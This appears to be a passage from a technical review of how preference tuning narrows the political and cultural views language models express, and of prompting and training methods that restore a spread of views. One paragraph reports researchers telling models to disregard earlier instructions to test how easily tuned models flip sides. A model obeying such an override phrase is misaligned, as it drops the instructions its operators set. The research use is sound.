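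The pattern on trained questions held when Liu and colleagues changed the random seed or the prompt, mixed in general tasks, trained all of the model's weights, or started from instruction-tuned models. They could not compare the results with the untrained base models because those models chose the first option on about 95% or more of the questions, the same bias that affected the survey studies.

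#### Why supervised fine-tuning amplifies too

SFT uses neither a reward nor a KL penalty, so the power of 1/β can't explain its 15 points. In theory, its cross-entropy loss should make a model match the mixture.

The score partly explains the amplification because it counts only a model's most probable answer. If a model learned a 70/30 mixture perfectly and gave the Democratic answer a probability of 70% on every question, that answer would always be the most probable. The model would score 100%, an amplification of 30 points, even though its probabilities matched the mixture exactly. The low confidence after SFT on a balanced mixture also suggests that SFT preserved much of the division in the data.

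Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities. Amplification fell on every path, most for SFT, but didn't disappear. They conclude that the scoring did not cause the amplification. However, their second score can also exaggerate. It measures which group's real survey answers a model is closer to, and the two groups often differ only slightly. If Democrats are split 55/45 and Republicans 45/55, a model at 70/30 counts as completely Democratic. It remains uncertain how much more lopsided the SFT models were than their training data.

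If they were more lopsided, overconfidence is a plausible cause. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on worked solutions to mathematics problems and sampled 100 solutions to each test problem at several points in training. As fine-tuning went on, the final answers, the sequences of arithmetic steps and the general content of the solutions all became less varied. They link this to a known tendency of large networks to become more certain than their accuracy justifies when trained for a long time. Repeated training on a fixed set of opinions could have a similar effect, though they did not test opinions.

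#### Where DPO and GRPO depart from the theory

When raters are evenly divided, the formula leaves the reference model's odds unchanged. DPO on a balanced mixture should therefore have kept confidence as low as it was after SFT, but confidence rose to about 0.7.

Chance may account for some of this. If Liu and colleagues assigned the labels at random, about 40% of the questions in a balanced mixture would have split their 25 variants 15 to 10 or more unevenly. At β = 0.1, the formula turns a 15-to-10 split into a 98% probability of the majority answer. The overall agreement score would stay near 50% because questions would tip in both directions. Such a model would look even-handed across the whole survey but give nearly the same answer each time to many individual questions.

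GRPO, by contrast, amplified the imbalance less than the theory predicts. Without a KL penalty, the best strategy is to give the majority's answer every time, as it was under Ziaei's survey-based reward, so GRPO should have amplified the imbalance most. But the two paths that ended with GRPO amplified it least.

Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO has little effect on a model that is already confident. GRPO compares eight answers to the same prompt, and if all eight give the same option, their rewards barely differ. A model that gives one option a probability of 97% will choose it all eight times in 78% of cases. The low amplification after DPO and GRPO, where confidence stayed above 0.85 at every mixture, may therefore show how little GRPO changed the model rather than how well it preserved the mixture.

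#### Reasoning before answering

In a second version of the experiment, the models reasoned in writing before they chose an option. For SFT and DPO, GPT-5.4 wrote reasoning supporting each assigned answer. The agreement scores then followed the mixture closely, with little or no amplification.

A model trained on 70% Democratic examples sided with Democrats on about 70% of the questions, but a user who repeated one of those questions would get the same side every time. The test used greedy decoding, and the models' confidence after reasoning was close to 1 at every mixture, so a model would repeat the same reasoning and answer. Sampling the reasoning might produce more variety, but the test did not measure that.

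#### Removing a lean that is already there

Liu and colleagues also tested whether later training can undo an earlier lean. They used SFT to make eleven versions of Llama, ranging from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, then trained each one further on all eleven mixtures.

A second round of SFT brought every model to equal agreement with both parties at a mixture between 40% and 60%, whatever its initial lean. With DPO, a balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of examples from the other side to reach equal agreement.

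The formula matches the experimental result. DPO used the partisan model itself as the reference model, and evenly divided preferences don't change that model's odds. If it gives the Democratic answer a probability of 99%, at least 61% of the preferences have to favor the other answer before the two are equally likely. At 99.99%, the figure is about 72%.

Paths that combined DPO with GRPO were the least dependable. With SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO, no mixture restored balance for 4 of the 11 versions of Llama, 5 of the 11 versions of Qwen and 8 of the 11 versions of OLMo. GRPO can only reward answers that the model produces. If the opposing answer has a probability of 0.1%, a set of eight attempts will include it less than 1% of the time.

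An earlier lean can also affect how easily a prompt changes the answers of a model that now looks neutral. Liu and colleagues told models to disregard their earlier instructions and give the opposing group's answer. Among models with two stages of training, those that had been neutral from the start switched 58% of their answers, while those that had begun with a clear lean and become neutral later switched only 5% to 7%.

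SFT data written by one model can pass that model's political lean to another, even when the data contains no opinions. Liu and colleagues had partisan Llama models answer questions on mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, then fine-tuned three smaller models on the answers. All three took on some of the lean of the model they had learned from.

### How close real training comes to the optimum

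Developers stop training long before a model reaches the theoretical optimum, so the million-to-one odds are a limit that trained models should not be expected to reach. Xiao and colleagues provide some evidence of the gap. When they trained Llama 2 7B with standard RLHF, the entropy of its output was 1.05 at β = 1 and 0.92 at β = 0.1. For OPT 1.3B, it was almost the same at both settings. If these models had come near the optimum, the smaller β would have raised the odds to the tenth power and should have reduced entropy much more. Entropy reflects wording as well as content, so this is only a rough check.

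The measured losses also vary, as they did after DPO in the two Olmo 3 lines. Xiao and colleagues think OpenAI relies on early stopping to limit the problem. They say this reduces the bias but can't eliminate it, because the training target is still biased.

Real models can also end up narrower than the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only mark an answer as acceptable or not. The ideal distribution would keep many acceptable answers, but a real network may be unable to represent it. In that case, if β is small, even a slight gain in the share of acceptable answers outweighs any loss of variety, so training tends towards a model that repeats a few safe answers. The paper predicts this effect qualitatively but doesn't estimate its size.

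#### Training without a KL penalty

Some recipes, including the GRPO stage in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, have no KL penalty. The theorem about powers of 1/β doesn't apply to them, but that is no reason to expect more variety.

Dang and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which a model chooses among several equally good answers and one bad one. Since the good answers all earn the same reward, any mixture of them is optimal. They prove that without a KL penalty, GRPO and a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, still settle on one good answer. Whichever good answer happens to come up more often early on gets reinforced more often, which makes it more frequent still. With a KL penalty, REINFORCE keeps the good answers in their original proportions, so it can't make them more varied.

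### When amplifying the majority is justified

Some disagreement among raters is only error. Suppose two answers to a factual question differ in one date, and each rater has a 20% chance of picking the wrong one. The raters split 80/20, and a model that reproduced that split would be wrong a fifth of the time. Counting the raters' verdict ten times over is reasonable here, since the split is evidence about which answer is correct. But if 20% of people hold a different view on immigration, their judgments are not errors, and counting the majority ten times over removes a real position from the model's answers.

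Slocum and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument. Quality dropped when they moved too far towards proportional answers, and they suggest that some overweighting of the majority helps by filtering out noise, much as a majority vote does. As an example of this noise, they cite a 37% rate of disagreement between raters in Anthropic's HH dataset, much of which researchers believe to be random. Korbak and colleagues describe that figure as disagreement between the raters and Anthropic's own researchers, which makes it weaker evidence of how often raters disagree with one another.

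The objection is strong for most of what preference data contain, such as judgments of accuracy, clarity and tone, but it doesn't justify the method on contested questions. With only one judgment per rater, we can't tell whether a split reflects error or conviction, and the same value of β applies to both.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) distinguishes independent errors, which cancel out when many judgments are combined, from shifts that push many raters in the same direction. These shared shifts remain after averaging and enter the reward model, and tuning then amplifies them. If such a shift moves raters from 50/50 to 52/48 on a pair of answers, tuning with a β of 0.1 turns that split into 69/31. Nobody has yet measured how large these shifts are in real preference data.

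## Whether missing views can be recovered without retraining

Preference fine-tuning can make an answer very rare without removing the model's ability to write it. A better prompt may bring back a view that the tuned model can still explain and argue for on request, but prompting alone may not be enough if training has damaged that ability.

### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues trained models to favour one side of a disagreement and then asked them for the other side. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. The questions are based on six dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures, such as collectivism versus individualism. Each question offers two reasonable actions, one for each end of a dimension. For example, one question on comfort with uncertainty is about whether to plan a trip in detail or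 leave the itinerary open.

The researchers trained twelve copies of each model, one towards each pole of each dimension. They used SFT on Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini. They also used RLHF on Llama and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. They kept about half of the questions for testing, including all those about work and family.

The default test measures whether the model chooses the trained pole when the prompt doesn't mention values. In the steering test, the model receives separate instructions to answer according to each pole, and a question counts as a success only if the model follows both. The recognition test measures whether the model can identify which answer expresses a described pole, and again it has to be right for both poles.

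| Llama 3.1, test questions | Before | After SFT towards one pole | After further training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained pole by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both poles | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes the answers for both poles | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The first figure is 50% because the results average over copies trained in opposite directions. Steering had already fallen to 27% after 48 of the more than 1,300 updates. The results were almost the same for work and family, so the models had learned a general lean and not just answers to particular topics.

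DPO had a less drastic effect when the KL penalty was strong. (Each β here is the reciprocal of the paper's value, so a smaller β still means a weaker penalty.) The models chose the trained pole almost every time at every β from 2 down to 0.05, but steering and recognition stayed above 80% at a β of 2 and fell below 25% only at 0.05. A model can therefore have an almost completely one-sided default and still take the other side when told to.

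With RLHF, the share of default answers at the trained pole rose from 52% to 92% as the penalty weight β was lowered from 0.2 to 0.001. Steering and recognition fell during training at every setting, and fell faster when the penalty was weaker. At the weakest penalty, training the reward model on preferences split 75/25 made the default answers as one-sided (93%) as training it on unanimous preferences, while a 55/45 split gave 70%. The RLHF figures are less reliable than the SFT ones because the trained models put an average of only 13% to 41% of their probability on the two answer letters.

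### Failed recognition or refusal

Steering can fail because the model doesn't identify the answer that fits the requested view, or because it identifies the answer but doesn't give it. After SFT, steering failed on 99% of the test questions, and the model also failed to identify the fitting answer on about nine in ten of those. The second cause can therefore explain only about a tenth of the failures.

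However, failing the recognition test doesn't prove that a model has lost the knowledge. Guessing would get both poles right about a quarter of the time, which is better than 11%. The trained models probably kept choosing the trained answer whatever the question was, as they did in the steering test.

The models' free-text answers support this reading. A language model rated each answer from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 fully expresses the requested side. When told to argue for the side that training had opposed, Llama scored 6.28 before SFT and 5.12 after. On average, the trained models still leaned towards the requested side in free text, though they almost never picked it when given two options.

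Dierking and colleagues trained the one-sided Llama models further, on recognition questions only. A few updates restored both recognition and steering, while the models' default position mostly stayed at the trained pole. In free text, the average steering score rose to 6.63, above its level before any of this training. Part of the recovery may come from similar wording in the recognition and steering prompts. One of the twelve models also gave usable free-text answers only 21% of the time. This step is itself retraining, but the models recovered quickly and on topics it did not cover, which suggests that they still had most of the knowledge.

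A second experiment used Pew questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans had opposing majorities. SFT towards one group reduced steering on political questions from 46% to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%, so steering and recognition do not always fall together. Training on recognition then raised both to about 65%.

This one-sided training is harsher than ordinary post-training, which combines many goals and seldom pushes every example towards the same value. Dierking and colleagues say that their setup does not represent deployed models. GPT-4.1 mini was highly steerable on CDEval before the experiment, even though it had already been through OpenAI's own post-training. So most tuned models can probably still express, when prompted, views that are missing from their default answers.

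### Raising the temperature

The simplest way to get more varied answers is to raise the sampling temperature. A temperature of T raises the odds between two possible next words to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 1.5, an 80/20 choice between two synonyms becomes 72/28, but a 99/1 choice between two positions only becomes 95.5/4.5.

A long reply contains hundreds of word choices, many of them between almost equally likely words, but the opinion it expresses may depend on one or two words where the model is almost certain. Raising the temperature therefore changes the wording long before it changes the opinion. A much higher temperature doesn't solve this, because it applies to every word and also makes unsuitable words more likely.

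Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to produce outcomes with stated probabilities and measured the gap in log probability between its two most likely answers. The gap ranged from 3.75 to over 16. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split would take a sampling temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2. At 2, the second answer would appear about once in 1,100 tries.

In *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026), three tuned models answered survey questions at a temperature of 1.5. Their answers were still 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as those of their base models, measured by shared word pairs. Temperature also made little difference in Ziaei's tests on the World Values Survey.

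Changing the prompt between calls can do more. Jang and colleagues varied the question's wording and the order of its options while GPT-4o answered as different people, which reduced the error against Pew results by 21%. Some of that gain may be noise, since reordering options also pushes a model's average answers towards an even split. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that having a model reason in different languages broadened the range of cultural knowledge and values in its output.

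### Verbalized sampling

Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who identified typicality bias in preference data, also proposed a prompting method called verbalized sampling. A user who wants a joke about coffee asks the model to "generate 5 responses with their probabilities" instead of asking for a single joke. The full prompt also includes an instruction to sample at random from the full distribution. In a variant, the user asks only for responses with a probability below a threshold such as 0.10, and a lower threshold gives more variety.

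The reasoning is that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any request. For one joke, that is the most common joke, but for several jokes with probabilities, it is a set of jokes that may resemble the spread in the pretraining text. When the researchers asked for US states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet's figures came close to how often each state appears in a large body of web text. Asking for one state at a time kept producing California and Texas.

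Researchers also tested verbalized sampling on poems at each stage of Tülu 3's post-training. The base model had a diversity score of 45.4%. After DPO, ordinary prompts kept 24% of that diversity, and verbalized sampling kept 67%.

Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for several answers at once. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, ordinary prompts scored 1.83, a request for a list scored 2.93, and verbalized sampling scored 3.01. The list helped less for poems, where the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 93% of valid answers for GPT-4o and 92% for a small Llama model, while verbalized sampling covered 78% and 89%.

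The main experiments on verbalized sampling did not include an opinion survey. The closest test was a simulated conversation in which the model plays a person who is asked to donate to a children's charity. Verbalized sampling brought the spread of donations closer to what people gave, and GPT-4.1 using it did about as well as a smaller model fine-tuned on the real conversations. Jang and colleagues tried the method on 100 Pew questions and found no statistically clear difference between it and asking the model how the public would answer.

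On contested questions, the method gives several answers, so an application has to show them all or draw one at random. Those answers may also state the same position in different words, so prompts that explicitly ask for answers based on different values may work better for opinions.

### Stating a distribution instead of sampling from it

Asking a model what share of a population would choose each answer replaces an opinion question with a factual one. Post-training rewards accurate answers to factual questions, so it is less likely to damage the model's ability to estimate these shares.

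Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three ways of getting a distribution of answers from a model. They read the probabilities of the answer letters, asked for 30 simulated answers in one reply, or asked for percentages. The models had to predict how particular groups would answer questions from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey about which books people would read. The table shows the average error, measured as total variation distance from people's answers.

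| Model | Letter probabilities | Sequence of 30 answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |

Random answering would have had an error of 0.363, so the letter probabilities did worse than chance and the other two methods did better. The 30-answer sequences were at a disadvantage, because even perfect sampling would produce an error of 0.115 with that few answers. Adjusting the letter probabilities with a temperature cut the error to 0.273 for GPT-4 but only to 0.469 for Llama, so the lost proportions were easier to recover from GPT-4's probabilities than from Llama's.

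Jang and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-4o. Eight prompts asked for one random answer at a time, some with step-by-step instructions for choosing at random, and each had an average error of at least 0.43. Two prompts that asked for the whole distribution had an error of 0.03. The step-by-step instructions failed because the model could not supply a random number to start from. When asked for one between 1 and 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. On Pew questions, where the prompt did not include the target distribution, asking the model to state the distribution gave an error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 for combining the answers of simulated people.

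*BehaviorBench* (2026) extends the finding to behavioural science tasks. Most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated a distribution of answers than when researchers sampled answers from them. Models trained to imitate human behaviour tended to be more accurate when sampled.

#### Base and tuned models on the same questions

Grief-Albert and colleagues compared the two methods in matched base and tuned models on 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey. For sampling, each model answered as a survey participant in its own words, without seeing any options. Another language model then matched each answer to an option. The table again shows total variation, averaged over the general public and six groups.

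| Model | Sampled answers, base | Sampled answers, tuned | Stated percentages, base | Stated percentages, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Sampling worked better with base models, while tuned models were usually better at stating percentages. Claude Opus 4.6, which has no public base version, had the lowest error for stated percentages, at 0.142.

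The experiment also indicates that the base models' spread of answers contained real, though imprecise, information about opinion and was not only noise. It used no lettered options, so a bias towards the answer labelled A could not affect the results. The base models beat random answering in only 11 of 21 comparisons by total variation, but in 20 of 21 by Wasserstein distance, which gives credit for answers close to the right part of the scale.

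#### What stated percentages leave out

The percentages a model states for a population's views can differ from the answers it gives. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, told three tuned models to answer World Values Survey questions as people from particular countries. On 37% of the questions, a model gave the highest percentage to one answer but would have chosen a different one. A good score for stated percentages is therefore weak evidence of which views a user will hear.

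The stated percentages were also no better than the letter probabilities at identifying the most popular answer. Their advantage was in how evenly they were spread across the answers, though they were slightly more even than people's actual responses. Evenly spread estimates can match a country's opinions misleadingly well. Olmo 3.1's percentages, requested without naming a country, were closer to opinion in Mongolia than in almost any of the other 65 countries and regions, apparently because Mongolian opinion is nearly evenly divided.

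Stated distributions can vary widely between models. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models to predict choices of flights, restaurants and products. Predictions differed more between Llama models of different sizes than between prompts given to the same model. Models may differ less on opinions than on these consumer choices, which had many options, but the result is a reason to check any stated distribution against real data.

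A little survey data can correct some of the errors without changing the language model. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) fitted a small regression model to two surveys and used it to adjust predictions for a third survey. The adjustment improved 86% to 93% of cases, depending on the survey. Adding examples of real survey results to the prompt did not consistently help, although Meister and colleagues had found that it helped every model they tested except GPT-3.5.

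### Combining communities and personas

Another approach is to produce several points of view separately and then combine them. Modular Pluralism, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses language models fine-tuned on texts from different communities. Each model gives a distribution of answers, and the method averages these distributions with equal weight. The method needs training for each community, but no survey results.

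*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the community models with prompts. A language model first chooses traits, such as education or religion, that matter for a question, and the method combines them into groups using public population statistics. A model then writes a typical persona for each group and several perspectives that people in the group might hold. For each perspective, a model predicts a distribution of answers, and the method averages these distributions within each group, then across groups.

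They tested both methods on 28,763 question-country pairs from GlobalOpinionQA. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon distance from people's answers, where lower is better.

| Model | Prompt naming only the country | Modular Pluralism | Demographic Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.322 | 0.329 | 0.287 |
| Phi 3.5 | 0.418 | 0.337 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.276 |

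Demographic Pluralism was the most accurate for every model, but part of the improvement may come from averaging itself. The researchers computed each prediction at a temperature of 0.1, which turns a 60/40 split into 98/2. A single prediction therefore puts nearly all the probability on one answer, and averaging many predictions restores some spread even if the perspectives are inaccurate. Weighting every group equally also worked slightly better than weighting groups by their share of the population, although population weights should have worked best if the predictions for each group were accurate. Wu and colleagues found that errors tended to be larger for groups with more weight.

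Personas can also turn groups into stereotypes. In the experiment by Grief-Albert and colleagues, tuned models exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size, while base models shrank them to about 70%. Meister and colleagues found that models playing Democrats answered "very unlikely" 13% of the time when asked whether they would read a given book, compared with 33% for real Democrats. Some answers may disappear altogether. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) tested simulated people on questions that allow several choices and found options that none of them selected.

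### Combining base and tuned models

Base models give more varied answers and tuned models follow instructions better, so developers could try to use both. For example, a base model could write the sampled opinions and a tuned model could estimate how common each one is. The results from Grief-Albert and colleagues support this division of work, though they did not test a combined system. Ziaei's prior mixing sent some questions to a second model, but both models were tuned.

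Developers who have the weights of both versions can also blend them. Jang and colleagues took the difference between a tuned model's weights and its base model's, and added varying amounts of it to the base. They asked each blend to produce answers with stated probabilities. For Qwen2.5, the average error was 0.20 for the base model, 0.46 for the tuned model, and 0.52 with 125% of the difference added. For OLMo 2 after SFT, the corresponding errors were 0.24, 0.32 and 0.41.

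Reducing the update brings back some of the base model's spread without further training, but it also removes part of the model's usefulness as an assistant. The test used artificial probabilities, so it doesn't show whether a blend would recover particular opinions. Users of most commercial models can't try either approach, because the companies don't release the base versions.

### What prompting can and cannot reverse

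Prompting works best when a model has a one-sided default but can still be steered. A user can then ask for a particular view, or for several. To get views in realistic proportions, an application can have the model estimate what percentage of a group holds each view, use a random number generator to pick a view according to those percentages, and tell the model to answer from that view. Meister and colleagues recommend doing the sampling outside the model. The mix of views can only be as accurate as the estimated percentages, and the answers may still exaggerate what the group believes.

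No prompt in these studies made a tuned model reliably produce independent random answers from one call to the next. Prompting also fails when training has damaged the model's ability to adopt a requested view, as in the most heavily trained models of Dierking and colleagues. In those models, part of the opposing view reappeared in free-text answers, and a little retraining recovered most of it. A prompt cannot supply a view that the model never learned or learned only as a caricature.

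Even where prompting can recover a missing view, someone has to know that it is missing. A person who asks a neutral question gets the model's default answer, so to show them other views, the developer would have to build that request into the product or change the training.

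## Training methods that keep or restore the range of views

Developers can also try to prevent the narrowing during training by changing the KL penalty, the reward, the training goal or the data. Researchers have tested methods of each kind, mostly on open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Some tests measured opinions, while others measured only how much the text varied.

### Changing the penalty

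#### Soft Preference Learning

In ordinary RLHF and DPO, the coefficient β sets both how strongly training rewards variety and how closely it ties the model to the reference model. Soft Preference Learning, a method from Slocum and colleagues, uses a separate coefficient, α, for variety. The model maximizes

average reward + α × entropy(π) + β Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. If a share p of raters prefers A to B, the best possible model has the odds

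π(A)/π(B) = (π_ref(A)/π_ref(B))^(β/α) × (p/(1−p))^(1/α)

At α = 1, the second factor is the raters' odds, and the reference model has less influence. Suppose SFT has cut one of two views to 1% and raters are evenly divided between them. Ordinary preference tuning leaves that view at 1%, but tuning with α = 1 and β = 0.1 raises it to 39%.

The method also has a version that, like DPO, needs no reward model. For a preferred answer y and a rejected answer y′, the loss is

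−log σ(α log[π(y)/π(y′)] − β log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

The ratio α/β acts like a temperature on whole answers. Ordinary temperature flattens the probabilities for each word, so small errors accumulate over a long reply. Flattening the probabilities of whole answers preserves their ranking, so an incoherent answer remains less likely than a good one.

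To test Soft Preference Learning, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on Anthropic's HH dataset with β at 0.1 and sampled 16 replies to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three diversity measures with each of three quality measures. On all nine pairings, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than sampling from a DPO model at higher temperatures. On six, it also beat the DPO model combined with sampling rules that exclude unlikely words.

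Another test used the 60 statements of the Political Compass, an online political quiz. Each model wrote 32 replies to each statement, and GPT-4o-mini rated every reply from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). With α/β at 2, the ratings for a typical statement varied more than the DPO model's. Raising the DPO model's temperature to 1.4 produced about as much variation but less coherent text. The test did not compare the replies with people's opinions, so it doesn't show whether the wider spread reflects those opinions more accurately.

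The formula suggests this setting is still far from proportional. The table shows how often the best possible model would give the majority's answer if raters were split 80/20, β were 0.1 and the reference model gave both answers equal probability.

| α/β | α | Majority's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 0.1 | 99.9999% |
| 1.2 | 0.12 | 99.999% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 97% |
| 10 | 1 | 80% |
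| 11 | 1.1 | 78% |

Slocum and colleagues trained models at ratios up to 11, slightly beyond the proportional setting. The text stayed mostly intelligible, but its quality fell, perhaps because giving the majority some extra weight filters out raters' mistakes. They therefore recommend setting α between its value in ordinary DPO and 1. Like β, α is the same for every prompt, so raising it also makes the model more likely to give answers that most raters rightly rejected.

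Their mathematics tests show that more variety can make answers less accurate for users who ask only once. On easy school-level problems, a DPO model was right on 34% of single attempts, compared with 24% for a model trained with α/β at 1.1. More variety helped on hard problems, where the obvious approach often fails, if the model could try repeatedly. With 128 attempts per problem, the DPO model found the right answer at least once for 49% of them, compared with 58% for the more varied model.

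#### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues asked which penalty would make a model reproduce the reward model's preferences exactly, so that

π*(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

They found that the penalty must be the entropy term with a weight of 1 plus, at most, terms that don't affect the result. The proof is much like the one for the best possible model under a KL penalty. The resulting objective is the Soft Preference Learning objective with α = 1 and β = 0, which doesn't use the reference model.

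In practice, preference matching produced bad text. Perplexity measures how improbable a model's words are on average, and a high value usually means unnatural writing. OPT 1.3B, a small model, had a perplexity of about 2,344 after preference matching, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the cause is the vast number of possible meaningless texts. If a nonsensical answer scores 10 points lower than a sensible one, it is about 22,000 times less likely. But if there are a million such answers for every sensible one, the model will still write nonsense 98% of the time.

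They therefore use the reference model to identify plausible text. In their conditional version, an answer receives only the entropy term if the reference model gives it a probability above a threshold, and the usual KL penalty otherwise. To test this version, they took pairs of answers to the same prompt and compared the language model's relative probabilities with the reward model's preferences. The table shows the mismatch between the two for Llama 2 7B at β = 1. A mismatch of zero would be perfect.

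| Training | Mismatch | Perplexity | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 2.23 | 4.82 | 108 |
| Conditional, threshold 0.5 | 1.62 | 5.08 | 227 |
| Conditional, threshold 0.3 | 1.57 | 5.64 | 254 |
| Conditional, threshold 0.1 | 1.71 | 10.73 | 256 |

The best threshold reduced the mismatch by 29%, with a modest rise in perplexity. At β = 0.1, which is closer to common practice, the largest reduction was only 13%, from 1.53 to 1.33.

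Despite the closer match, the wording was less varied as measured by entropy, which at β = 1 was 1.05 after standard RLHF and 0.79 with the threshold at 0.3. These figures appear to be averages per token, and the answers with the threshold were more than twice as long, so whole answers may still have become more varied.

A model that matches raters' preferences between texts may also still not match their preferences between opinions. Suppose a model can express support for car-free streets in 100 equally good ways and opposition in 10. If all 110 answers have the same score, a perfectly matched model supports car-free streets 91% of the time, even though raters prefer neither side.

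### Using several reward functions

A single reward function often can't represent people who rank answers differently, and no penalty can fix this. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) replace it with several reward functions, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the functions that score the first answer higher have a combined weight equal to the share of people who prefer it.

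In the earlier car-free streets example, 55% of raters held one ranking and 45% held another, and a single reward model scored the compromise highest instead of the majority's choice. Two reward functions, one for each ranking, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, reproduce the raters' split on all three pairs.

A developer would then fine-tune a separate language model on each reward function. An application could choose one of these models at random for each request, according to the weights. This would preserve the population's split even if each model always gave the answer its reward function scores highest. The application could also show all the models' answers together, or let users choose a model.

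The method works without data on who made each judgment, but it requires several judgments per pair of answers. It can't recover the actual groups in the population, because different mixtures of rankings can produce the same splits. For the same reason, it can match the split on every pair and still wrongly estimate how many people would rank each answer first.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward functions is computationally intractable in general, but a small set can come close. If we could pick k people at random and use their true preferences as the reward functions, the average squared error would be at most 1/(4k). With eight people, that bound is 0.031, or an error of about 18 percentage points on a pair that divides people evenly.

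Halpern and colleagues train the reward functions one after another. The first learns the share of raters who preferred each answer, and each later one learns to correct the remaining error. They trained eight versions of Llama 3 8B on each of four preference datasets. Two to four reward functions together were better calibrated than the best possible single function, and the improvement levelled off at about six.

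This comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because it counts only which answer a single function ranks higher. The function is treated as predicting that 100% of people prefer one answer in every pair, even when people are evenly divided. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can express a nearly even split through a small score gap, which the comparison ignores. Counting only the ranking does make sense for a language model that training pushes hard towards the top-scoring answer, since that model would mostly follow the ranking.

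Halpern and colleagues did not fine-tune any language models on the reward functions. Instead, they had each function rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, which for three of the datasets came from PRISM. The functions ranked the answers differently, but this doesn't show what assistants trained on them would say, or how good their answers would be. Each extra reward function also adds a round of training, and using the whole set means storing and running several language models.

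The paper also proves that developers can remove outlying reward functions without losing much calibration. An outlier is a function whose rate of disagreement with people exceeds a chosen multiple of the lowest possible rate, plus a margin. This rule could remove a function that represents a real minority. If 10% of people disagree with everyone else on every pair, the minority's function disagrees with a randomly chosen person 90% of the time, and the majority's function does so 10% of the time. A developer who set the multiple at five, with no margin, would remove the minority's function.

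### Setting a target for the mix of stances

The methods so far infer the right mix of answers from raters' preferences. With stance-distribution matching, which Dierking and colleagues propose, a developer chooses the mix directly. The model still maximizes reward, but it pays an extra penalty when its stances depart from the target. Written with β as the strength of the usual penalty and λ as the strength of the new one, the objective is

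average reward − β KL(π‖π_ref) − λ KL(s‖q)

Here s is the share of the model's answers that take each stance, and q is the target share.

For a single prompt, Dierking and colleagues prove that the best possible model changes only how often each stance appears. Among answers with the same stance, the relative probabilities are the same as under ordinary RLHF, so training can still favour clear and polite answers within each stance. The share of each stance is proportional to

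(its share under RLHF)^(β/(β+λ)) × (its target share)^(λ/(β+λ))

Suppose β is 0.1, raters are split 80/20 between two stances, and the developer's target is also 80/20. Ordinary RLHF would give the majority stance 99.9999% of the time. The new objective lowers this to 93% with λ at 1 and to 82% with λ at 10. Unlike preference matching, the new objective isn't affected by the number of ways to word a stance, because it counts all the wordings together.

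During training, one language model classifies whether a prompt concerns the value in question, and another rates each answer from 1 to 7 between the two opposing stances. An answer gets extra reward if its stance has recently appeared less often than its target share, and loses reward if it has appeared more often. For example, if a stance has a target share of 25% and a recent share of 50%, an answer with that stance loses log 2, or about 0.69.

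Dierking and colleagues tested the method in two runs on an SFT version of Llama 3 8B. Both runs used free-text versions of the questions about cultural values from their steering experiments. In each run, a reward model favoured one side of one value, while the new penalty applied to another value. The distance from the target is a KL divergence, so lower is better.

| Value with a target | Distance from target, before → after | Rewarded side of the other value, before → after |
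|---|---|---|
| Attitude to unequal power | 0.58 → 0.24 | 43% → 97% |
| Individualism or collectivism | 1.12 → 0.67 | 82% → 91% |

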